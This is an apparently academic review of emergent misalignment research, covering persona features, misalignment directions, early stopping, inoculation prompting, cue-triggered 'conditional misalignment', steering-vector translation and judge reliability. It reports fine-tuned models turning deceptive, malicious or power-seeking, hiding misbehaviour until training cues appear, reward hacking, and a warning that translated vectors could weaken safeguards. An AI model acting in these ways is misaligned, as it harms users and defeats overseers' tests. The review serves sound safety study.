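Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for shared mechanisms in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of the model on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight subjects, such as health and car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that had become more active. They selected 1,000 candidates from 2.1 million features, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

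The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Its activity also distinguished every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. When the team mixed bad examples into good data, the feature became more active at 5% bad examples, a level at which their behavioural test still detected no misalignment.

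Even in GPT-4o, the features involved depended on the training data. Training on obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Insecure code produced the most distinctive features and behaviour. The OpenAI results are therefore stronger evidence for a common explanation than for a fixed set of components.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each model on harmful medical, legal and security advice, and compared it with a copy trained on good advice in the same subject. In all four models, training on the harmful advice strengthened features related to jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play.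 It weakened features related to refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant.

The features and their strength differed between models. One feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, far more than any single feature in the other three models. Each family's features come from its own autoencoders, so the features match across families by human-readable category, not by vector. Vetter and colleagues chose candidates partly by looking for the kinds of feature that earlier work had linked to misalignment, so some agreement is unsurprising. Most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection with alignment.

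Selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, because random features had much less effect. In three of the models, the team also steered with 50 random features from the same pool of strongly changed features. The chosen features produced misaligned answers 2.2% to 4.6% of the time on average, and the random ones at most 0.2%. However, the features that induced the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 could not reliably reduce it in models fine-tuned on different subjects.

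Runjin Chen and colleagues developed a more general method in 2025. Starting from a description of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophancy", it compares the model's average activations under prompts that encourage the trait with those under prompts that discourage it. As Lambert explains, the difference is a "persona vector" that can be used to monitor or steer the trait. Both prompting and fine-tuning shift activations along these vectors, which suggests that the two can change a model's character through the same mechanism.

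In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) turn these findings into a broad account of AI assistants. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict what an example will teach a model, a developer should ask what sort of character would give that answer in that situation.

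This explains why training on insecure code can cause broad misalignment, but the effect disappears if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is the same in both cases, but someone who inserts a security hole unasked is probably careless or malicious, while someone who does it on request is following instructions.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) adds further support by linking the assistant's character to a direction in activation space. Marks and colleagues point out that the same direction exists in the models' pretrained versions, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Assistant training apparently did not create it.

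If this account is right, the same process could produce very different models, because two developers may train on text with different characters in it or refine different assistants. The account would then be universal in the sense that the same explanation applies to every model, and it would lead us to expect variation between them.

That flexibility also makes the account hard to test. Some assistants state that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, which is an odd mistake for a character who is good at mathematics. Marks and colleagues reply that the underlying model is trying to portray a competent assistant but lacks the ability to do so consistently. This is plausible, but it could explain almost any failure. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account covers, and they note that features learned in pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret. A sharper test would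 be to predict which models a given dataset will corrupt, and by how much.

### A direction that fails to transfer

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge both the convergent direction and the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They suspected that the vectors had converged because the training datasets were alike. The medical, financial and sports datasets cover different subjects, but in each one a user asks for advice and the assistant gives a harmful reply. The insecure code dataset has a different format.

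To test this, they fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on datasets with different formats and extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned model. They also rewrote some datasets to change the format without changing the content. For instance, a bad answer about blood donation became code that applies the same false rule. The table shows the cosine similarity between directions, averaged over layers.

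| Base model | Datasets compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | +0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | +0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | +0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | +0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

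The format of the training data affected the directions more than its subject did. In chat format, bad medical advice and a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos produced similar directions. The directions from medical advice in chat format and from the same advice translated into code were less similar. The code versions also caused less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%.

Li and colleagues then tried to use one model's direction to reduce misalignment in another. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction derived from the Olmo model trained on insecure code more than tripled the original rate, to 15.28%.

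Both Olmo models started from the same base model, so a mismatch between different base models' activations cannot explain this failure. A component can fail to transfer even within one base model if the training data are different enough. But this is only one test, and the geometry does not explain the result. If the two directions are almost at right angles, removing one should leave the other nearly intact and cause little change, not a large rise. Perhaps the insecure-code direction overlaps with something that was restraining the medical model. Removing random directions would show whether the rise is specific to the insecure-code direction.

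### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues did find a regularity that held across models and datasets. They measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data, using the original model's activations before any fine-tuning:

d(x) = 1 − cos( h(x), c )

Here h(x) is the activation on prompt x, c is the average activation on the training prompts, and cos is cosine similarity. Another language model scored the fine-tuned model's answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100. The experiment covered twelve combinations of model and dataset, drawn from four datasets and six models in the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families.

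Prompts closer to the training data received more evil answers in all twelve trained models. The average Spearman correlation between distance from the training data and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance rose. The average for the original models was only −0.07, so the prompts alone did not explain the pattern.

The figure of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts individual answers. It comes from the layer with the best result in each case and from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooth out much of the noise. Li and colleagues also limited the 822 test prompts to ones they judged could receive an evil answer. For the three advice datasets, prompts near the training data tended to be more open-ended, which may itself leave more room for evil answers. Insecure code showed no strong link between distance and open-endedness,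 but distance still predicted evil answers.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) supports the idea of shared mechanisms, using a different measure of similarity. Models trained to be bad tutors in one subject were also bad tutors in others, but misalignment fell sharply when the task changed, even when the subjects were similar.

The failed transfer and the distance result are compatible because they concern different kinds of claim. With m standing for a fine-tuned model, the claims are:

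- Shared component: ∃v ∀m, removing v reduces misalignment in m
- Shared regularity: ∀m, misalignment in m falls as distance from m's own training data grows

The first claim requires a single vector shared by all models. The second refers to each model's own training data and activations, so it can hold even if no two models share a vector. The Olmo test counts against only the first claim, because the second describes a regularity in how a model's behaviour depends on its training.

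Before fine-tuning a model, a developer could measure how far prompts are from the new data and concentrate safety tests on the closest ones. This would not fix alignment failures, but it could help find them. The method would be the same for every model, although the prompts it selects would differ.

It is less clear whether the distance result also refutes the persona account. Li and colleagues compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models told to act evil. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.75 after fine-tuning and only −0.08 with the evil prompt. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a generally evil character.

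But the second average combines very different results. With the evil prompt, the correlation was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo. Olmo's correlation after fine-tuning was almost the same, at −0.65, so the test cannot distinguish fine-tuning from the evil prompt in that model. The persona account also allows a model to be more evil in some situations than in others. Fine-tuning might strengthen a bad character most in situations that resemble the training examples, which would produce the distance pattern.

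The regularity has limits. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, the evilness of the answers changed a great deal, but distance barely predicted the changes, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction fitted separately to each fine-tuned model predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found emergent misalignment very sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers corrected for length, they could make cured models misaligned again.

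Distance also predicts only which prompts will bring out misbehaviour in a given model, not which models will misbehave most. Explaining why Ministral-3-14B and Qwen3.8-27B responded so differently in the EMERGE experiments would require a measurement that can be compared across models.

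## The case for general procedures with model-specific results

A universal method can treat different models differently. A rule for measuring each model and then choosing its treatment, like the one for Ash, Birch and Cedar, can count as one procedure. Similarly, opticians give every patient the same eye test but prescribe different lenses. In alignment, the measurement might determine how long to train, which prompt to use or how strongly to steer.

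This position requires less similarity between models than the argument from shared mechanisms does, because two models can differ internally as long as the procedure works on both.

### Stopping before misalignment appears

Joel Schreiber and Ariel Goldstein tested early stopping in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code. The open models came from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families and had 4 to 671 billion parameters. Because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment a little, they also trained a second copy of each model on secure code for comparison. They trained all but one of the open models with two random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training.

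The test consisted of 240 unfinished sentences, 30 for each of eight kinds of misalignment, such as deception and power-seeking. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the results from 0 to 10, with 10 for full alignment. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 ended the friendship after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it tracked the person down with a gun. The measure of emergent misalignment is

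gap = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code

and a model counts as misaligned if its gap is statistically significant.

GPT-4o had a gap of 2.38 points. Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned with both seeds, and three more were misaligned with one. The count depends partly on the threshold. Llama-3.1-70B had a gap of 0.99 with its first seed and just missed significance (p = 0.051), while Qwen3-235B's gap of 1.02 counted as misaligned.

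Larger models tended to have larger gaps (r = 0.67), but the correlation depends on a few models above 200 billion parameters. EMERGE, which tested none that large, found no such pattern. Models that started out more aligned also lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60). However, initial alignment did not predict the gap between the twins (r = −0.15), so these models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

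To test the remedy, Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each open model every few steps over about 40 steps of training. They then looked for the latest copy that did not differ significantly from its secure-code twin. They measured how much of the task it had learned by

task learned = (c₀ − c_t) / (c₀ − c_end)

where c is the security of the model's code at the start, at step t and at the end. Writing insecure code stands in here for a skill that a developer wants the model to acquire. The table shows all seven runs in which an open model became misaligned.

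| Model | Seed | Final gap | Last safe step | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Second | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Second | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | First | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Second | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Second | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Second | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |

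All seven runs had a safe copy, and in five of them that copy had learned at least 90% of the task. The last safe step ranged from 8 to 36, so the same procedure leads to different settings for different models.

Schreiber and Goldstein describe the remedy as working across four families, but these seven runs come from only three, because neither GPT-OSS model became misaligned. Truthfulness, measured separately on TruthfulQA, fell in at least one model from each of the four families. Early stopping avoided that loss in 11 of 13 runs, and the models in those runs still learned an average of 99% of the task. In the other two, truthfulness fell before the model had learned more than 6% of the task.

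OpenAI does not give customers intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so the researchers lowered its learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This reduced the gap from 2.38 to 0.56 points and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Early stopping did much worse when the training data contained reckless medical advice. All 12 open models became misaligned, most within the first few steps. Eleven had a safe copy, but these copies had completed on average only 38.6% of the training progress, measured by the fall in prediction error, and none had reached 90%. Bad medical advice is close to the harmful behaviour that the test measures, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that misbehaviour is strongest near the training data. Early stopping works only if the model learns the task before it starts to misbehave elsewhere, and with some datasets this does not happen.

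Early stopping also worked less uniformly under adversarial prompts, which the researchers tried on two models. With a system prompt meant to make it evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained version and 36% for the twin trained on secure code. Early stopping had therefore removed most of the effect of the insecure code. In Qwen3-235B, three such prompts produced misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time after early stopping, 52% to 53% after full training and 21% to 27% in the secure-code twin. Although both early-stopped models had passed the ordinary test, early stopping had mostly hidden Qwen's misalignment.

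### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts rather than the length of training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. They put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training. The resulting model answered in English, but often still in capitals.

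One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model less when the training answers are already likely. An instruction to speak Spanish makes a Spanish answer likely, so training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general. To test this, researchers first taught a Qwen model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish and someone called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the explicit instruction to speak Spanish, which supports the explanation. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

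Inoculation also works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that one prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced the misalignment that GPT-4.1 acquired from three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art. Inoculation also worked in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and in GPT-4.1-mini, where Schreiber and Goldstein found that it cut misalignment from roughly 20% to 3%. This comes close to a shared component, but side effects can differ between models. For instance, inoculating against Spanish made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to use capitals, but not Qwen2.5-7B.

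A developer still has to choose the prompt, and another paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), proposed a general rule for doing so. The developer tries several candidates on the model before training and picks the one that most strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour. In four of the five cases tested, prompts that brought out the behaviour more strongly tended to give more protection after training, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90.

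The fifth case was a pretrained Qwen 2 model that did not follow instructions well. None of the candidate prompts made it cheat on coding tests, so the rule could not rank them, even though some protected the model when the team trained with them. Small changes in wording also mattered. In a Gemma model, replacing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if the above solution is correct" made the prompt much less effective against sycophancy.

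Inoculation prompting is also unreliable when a model refuses to show the unwanted behaviour, as many models do with hate speech. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompt with a small set of added parameters. They trained these parameters on the unwanted trait alone, kept them attached but fixed during the main training, then discarded them. This worked in all three set-ups designed to defeat prompts. However, the balance between suppressing the bad trait and learning the good one varied greatly across nine set-ups with Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma models.

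### Misbehaviour that returns on cue

A model that passes a standard test after one of these remedies may still misbehave under other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) looked for such behaviour after three common remedies. The paper defines misalignment as conditional if it appears only when a prompt contains cues from training.

The first remedy is to mix good examples into the bad data. GPT-4o trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to the usual eight questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the team used a system prompt to have the models format their answers as Python strings, which made the task resemble coding, misaligned answers rose to 25.0% for the model trained on 90% insecure code and 22.3% for the one trained on 20%.

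The second remedy, further training on good examples, left much less misbehaviour than the first. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding cue. The cue still had an effect, since this was about ten times the rate without it, but the remedy had removed nearly all the misbehaviour.

Inoculation prompting, the third remedy, produced the least predictable cues. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt became misaligned again under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code reacted this way.

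In another experiment, the training data included answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but telling them never to adopt unexpected characters brought the claim back in many answers. This effect varied widely between runs, and far fewer cues triggered the claim in models trained with a second inoculation prompt.

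Attempts to reduce these cues have also had model-specific results. Dubiński and colleagues trained each model on its own answers instead of another model's. When they reused the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. The change substantially helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped DeepSeek more than Qwen.

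These experiments were small, and inoculation may work better in full-scale training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that this is partly because those models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning. But the evaluations behind the 75% to 90% figure did not include the inoculation prompt, so they don't show how the models would respond to it.

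A newer version of inoculation has more consistent results. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) identified a set of examples without the unwanted trait, 5% of the data. They repeated this set until it made up a quarter of training and paired its examples with varied prompts that did not ask for the trait. They gave the remaining examples the inoculation prompt.

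The team tested this on six combinations of model and trait, using Mistral, Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. In all six, when prompts did not request the unwanted trait, it appeared less often with this method than with ordinary inoculation. The size of the benefit varied, but its consistency is good evidence for a shared procedure. However, the models still showed the trait on request, and the method depends on finding clean examples. When the team put contaminated examples in the clean set, the trait appeared much more often.

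Other variants still have the old weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes one that uses an invented token in its prompts. On one set of questions, cues related to the training raised its misalignment score from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51.

### Translating a vector between models

A map between two models' activations can translate a steering vector from one model to the other. To fit such a map, researchers give both models the same ordinary inputs and record their activations, A_S(x) in the source model and A_R(x) in the receiving model. They then choose a matrix W and a vector b so that, as nearly as possible,

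A_R(x) ≈ W·A_S(x) + b

The two activations can have different lengths, because W can turn a list of 4,096 numbers into one of 8,192. Now suppose a steering vector d_S moves the source model's activation from s to s + d_S. The map's prediction for the receiving model moves from W·s + b to W·s + W·d_S + b. The b cancels, leaving a change of W·d_S. Scaled to length 1, the translated vector is

d_R = W·d_S / ‖W·d_S‖

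Developers can then add d_R to the receiving model's activations at a suitable strength. The map itself requires no examples of misbehaviour.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted their map W to the output vectors of 100,000 tokens in two models. A language model stores an output vector for each token and uses it to calculate how likely that token is to come next, so the team could fit W without running any inputs through the models.

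Lee and colleagues translated steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. In most cases, the translated vectors changed the larger model's multiple-choice answers much as its own vectors did. Translated vectors also reduced toxic text in GPT-2 models. All these transfers were between models of the same family with the same vocabulary. Token geometry was much less similar among the Gemma 2 models they studied, so similarity is not guaranteed even within a family.

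In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) fitted maps on ordinary inputs and used them to translate vectors from smaller to larger models in three families. They applied this method to unsafe tool calls, which are requests by a model to run software for a harmful purpose. The rate of unsafe calls fell by 7.65 percentage points in a Ministral model and 35.15 in Llama-3.1-70B. For Qwen, they selected no setting to reduce unsafe calls because the model had made no relevant calls in the tests used to choose one.

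To use the procedure, developers still need access to the receiving model's activations and have to tune the steering strength on its behaviour. Bonás and colleagues also found that translated vectors were not consistently better than vectors derived from the receiving model itself. Translation may be most useful when a well-aligned model misbehaves too rarely to provide enough examples for its own vector. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, since the reduction in Llama ranged from about 12 to 39 points depending on which model judged the calls.

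Mapping between families is harder. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained partly nonlinear maps for seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using several layers of the source model to predict each layer of the receiving one. These maps reproduced activations better than simpler maps did, with the largest gains between families, but pairs that included Gemma did worse than the rest.

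Sudakov and colleagues also translated activations between models so that one model's detector for invented answers could work on another. The detector scored about 0.66 to 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is too low to rely on. Each ordered pair of models needs its own translation map, so seven models require 42 maps and 20 would require 380. They also warn that people could use translated vectors to weaken a model's safeguards.

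### Universal in name only?

All these procedures require new work on each model, whether finding a stopping step, testing prompts or fitting a map. A critic could say that this is just starting again every time, even if we call it a universal method.

The early-stopping results partly answer the question. The last safe step for Qwen3-235B was 24 with one seed and 12 with the other, so even a stopping step chosen for that model would have been wrong for one of the runs. Stopping every run at step 8, the earliest in the table, might have avoided misalignment, but one Llama-3.1-70B run had learned none of the task even by step 12. A procedure can handle this variation by measuring each run instead of using a fixed setting.

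However, the measurement must not make success trivial. Stopping at step 0 would always prevent misalignment from fine-tuning, but the model would learn nothing. Early stopping is a substantial method only because it is also meant to preserve most of the task learning. The medical results show that it can fail at this, so evidence can refute the claim that it works on every model.

Testing eight saved copies and their eight twins on 720 completions each takes 11,520 completions, which is far less work than inventing a new method. Making the twins is a bigger problem, because it requires a harmless version of the training data, and a developer who had one would normally train on that instead. "Safe" means only that the test found no significant difference. A smaller test finds fewer differences, so a developer who tests less will tend to approve later and riskier copies. It would be better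 to require evidence that the difference is below a fixed limit.

The critic's best evidence is conditional misalignment. A procedure that uses a test to choose its settings will miss any problems the test misses, and these can differ between models. For example, a developer who relied on the ordinary test would not have known that early stopping worked less well on Qwen3-235B than on DeepSeek-V3.1.

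Adding adversarial prompts to the test would have caught the problem in Qwen, and the procedure would still be the same for every model. But such prompts cover only the cues that someone thinks to try, and few people would have thought to try asking the model to be truth-seeking. The procedure can therefore be universal only if its measurement is reliable on every model, and showing this is harder than showing that each model has a good setting.

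## Whether the differences are real and can be predicted

The case for model-specific alignment methods is strong only if the differences between models are real and nothing predicts them. If the differences are mostly measurement error, the argument from variation loses its first premise. If they are real but follow from features that a developer can check in advance, one procedure can adjust for them. Both the evidence that models differ and any procedure that measures a model before aligning it depend on the quality of the measurement.

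### Scoring the same answers twice

Most figures on emergent misalignment come from a language model that scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment. Researchers usually count coherent answers that score below 30 as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested how much the results depend on these choices by scoring identical answers from three models in several ways. One model had been fine-tuned on a legal dataset. The other two were copies of Llama-3.1-8B that the team fine-tuned on odd but harmless data: unpopular tastes in art and music, and correct answers with a scatological theme.

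| Training data | Judge | Misaligned if below 30 | Misaligned if 30 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | 26.87% | 42.00% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o mini | 3.72% | 9.62% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-5 mini | 8.02% | 12.87% |
| Scatological | GPT-4o mini | 3.15% | 6.78% |
| Scatological | GPT-5 mini | 5.18% | 7.18% |

Changing how answers scoring exactly 30 were treated changed the legal model's rate by 15 percentage points. This can happen because judges tend to give round scores. In one experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, more than four-fifths of the answers scored either 20 or 30.

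Gupta and colleagues recommend averaging all the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge gives 30 a probability of 60% and 20 a probability of 40%, the average is 26, which is misaligned under either rule. This method gave the legal model a rate of 32.71% whichever rule the team used. Averaging does not remove the difference between judges, so two studies with different judges could still report rates of 4% and 8% for the same behaviour.

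Comparisons within a study are more reliable. In the table, the datasets come in the same order whichever judge and rule are applied to all of them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* reports a similar result for 75 training runs, in which the cut-off greatly affected the size of the effect but hardly changed its direction. Misalignment fell in 98.7% of runs with a cut-off of 20 and in 96.0% with a cut-off of 40, while the average fall grew from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points.

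Judges also miss misaligned answers. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes experiments that put harmful examples in the prompt instead of the training data. A person checked 80 of the answers and confirmed all 14 that the judge had marked as misaligned, but found 20 more that it had missed. The sample deliberately included borderline cases, so the judge probably misses a smaller share overall. All 20 came from conditions meant to cause misalignment, which suggests that the judge understated a real effect.

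A 2025 study by Dickson, cited by Domingues and colleagues, found that misalignment rates are also highly sensitive to response format. Dubiński and colleagues used Python-string prompts that brought out misalignment the usual questions had missed, which suggests that the effect can be large. A better judge would not remove this effect, because the model's answers themselves change with the format. A ranking of models that is accurate for one format may therefore be wrong for another.

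Even a perfect judge cannot show what caused the misaligned answers. With weighted scoring, the two Llama models trained on harmless data had misalignment rates of 5.88% and 4.52%. Gupta and colleagues compare these with a published rate of 4.01% after training on deliberately misaligned code. Without a control model trained on harmless data, a researcher could easily blame bad training data for an effect that any unusual data would produce.

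### Differences that survive

In EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues checked whether the differences between eight models depended on the choice of judge or cut-offs. The two judges ranked the models in the same order, and their scores for any one model differed by at most 0.028, while the models' overall scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. Across 15 combinations of cut-offs for alignment and coherence, the two most susceptible and two least susceptible models kept their ranks, and only the middle four changed order.

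The judges could still share the same mistakes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with each other at 0.80 but with a human annotator at only about 0.60. The human labels came from a sample with many difficult answers, which probably exaggerates the gap. Agreement with the annotator was especially low for deception, at 0.44 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, which weakens the finding that deception rose in almost every model.

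Errors that affect all models equally cannot create differences between them, but some errors depend on which model wrote the answer. Most of the human-labelled answers came from one model family, and agreement with the annotator was lower on answers from other families, by 0.103 for one judge and 0.043 for the other. Errors of this size might reorder models with similar scores, but they are unlikely to explain why Ministral-3-14B changed so much and Qwen3.8-27B hardly at all.

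Random variation in training is a bigger concern, because EMERGE used only one seed. Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* gives a rough measure of this variation, since 11 of their open models were trained with two seeds. The gap between a model trained on insecure code and the same model trained on secure code typically differed by about 0.7 points out of 10 between seeds. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the gap changed sign, from +0.33 to −0.37.

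The differences between models were larger, with average gaps from −0.97 to 3.74. By a rough calculation from the published figures, chance accounts for about a sixth of the variance between single runs, and the model accounts for the rest. Without DeepSeek-V3.1, which had by far the largest gap, chance accounts for just over a quarter.

Measurement error therefore does not refute the first premise, but it undermines many finer comparisons, such as the ranking of EMERGE's middle four models or any comparison of rates from studies that used different judges.

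### Two results on size

If the large differences are real, they may still be predictable. Model size would be the most convenient predictor because developers know it before they start, but the two studies' findings about it seem to conflict.

| | Schreiber and Goldstein | Domingues and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, with 4 to 671 billion parameters | 8, with 4 to 70 billion parameters |
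| Architecture | Dense and mixture-of-experts | Dense only |
| Training data | Insecure code | 13 datasets |
| Learning rate | Chosen for each model | The same for all |
| Runs | Two seeds for most models | One seed |
| Measure | Gap from a twin trained on secure code | Rise from the original model, as a share of the possible rise |
| Relation to size | r = 0.67, p = 0.012 | None clear |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. Schreiber and Goldstein counted all the parameters in both kinds of model and used an outside estimate of 200 billion for GPT-4o.

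The two results conflict much less than they seem to, because Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends on models larger than any in EMERGE. The fairest comparison is between the eight models in each study with at most 70 billion parameters. Their published scores give correlations of about 0.49 in Schreiber and Goldstein's study and −0.06 in EMERGE. With so few models, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (−0.33 to 0.89 and −0.74 to 0.67), and both are compatible with no relationship and with a fairly strong one. The exact strength of Schreiber and Goldstein's overall correlation is also uncertain, since the published gaps for all 13 models give about 0.79 instead of the reported 0.67.

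A threshold above 70 billion parameters would explain both results, but size might not be the cause. All the open models above 200 billion parameters use a mixture-of-experts design, and two of the three are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. Schreiber and Goldstein think size matters more than architecture because an earlier study of small models found this design less vulnerable. Their argument is reasonable, but it assumes the design has the same effect in large models.

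Their experiment with reckless medical advice provides further support, as the correlation with size was 0.90 across the 12 open models. They also cite a study by Chua and colleagues in which medical data made Qwen3-32B misaligned about 42% of the time and Qwen3-8B no more than 9%. But EMERGE tested the same two models and found Qwen3-8B slightly more susceptible.

This is a more direct conflict, but the effect of size may depend on the data, and EMERGE averages over 13 datasets. Its rankings usually agree well across datasets, but those from the medical and mathematics datasets correlate at only 0.33. A developer who relied on size alone could be right about medical data but not about other data.

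Release date does no better. EMERGE's two newest models were the least susceptible, but the third newest was Ministral-3-14B, the most susceptible of all.

A model's response to other training data is a more promising guide. The models rank similarly on most of EMERGE's datasets, so a trial run on one dataset usually gives a fair idea of how a model will compare with others on another. Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar pattern for truthfulness. Of 12 models, six became less truthful both after training on insecure code and after training on medical advice, four did so after neither, and two did so after only one. With 12 models, this could still be chance (p = 0.072). A trial run takes more work than looking up a model's size, but a developer can use it without knowing why the model is susceptible.

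### Geometry and steering

For steering, a developer may be able to make a prediction without a trial run. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using multiple-choice questions with one answer that shows the behaviour (y⁺) and one that does not (y⁻). For each question x, they recorded the model's activations with each answer and took the difference:

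δ = a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)

The steering vector s is the average of these differences over 250 questions. The team added s to the model's activations on 500 new questions and checked whether this made the answer with the behaviour more likely relative to the other answer.

Steering worked on average, but it had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Two measurements of the activations predicted which behaviours would respond well to steering.

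The first is directional agreement, the cosine similarity between the individual differences δ and their average s. The average is a good summary if the differences all point roughly the same way, but it may describe hardly any of them if they point in many directions.

The second is how well the activations for the two kinds of answer separate along the line between their averages. A standard measure of separation is

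d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / σ

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two averages on that line and σ is the typical spread around them. Suppose the averages are at 1 and −1. With a spread of 0.25, d′ is 8 and the groups hardly overlap. With a spread of 1, d′ is 2, and about 16% of each group would be on the wrong side of the midpoint if the points followed a normal distribution.

Behaviours with higher agreement and better separation showed larger effects and fewer reversals. The method of finding the vector mattered less. Braun and colleagues tried seven kinds of prompt, and the resulting vectors worked about equally well on average, even though their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07. In a longer account of the same research, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that steering is unreliable when no single straight direction approximates the behaviour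 well, and proposes measuring agreement and separation as a practical way to diagnose such cases.

The rule for Ash, Birch and Cedar needed a measurement of this kind, but Braun and colleagues used it only to predict which behaviours would respond to steering in one model. A universal procedure has to predict which models will respond. Da Silva and colleagues found no design feature that predicts this, but d′ might, because two models with the same design can have quite different activations. Measuring d′ for one behaviour in all 36 of their models, with the cut-off fixed beforehand, would show whether it predicts which models respond.

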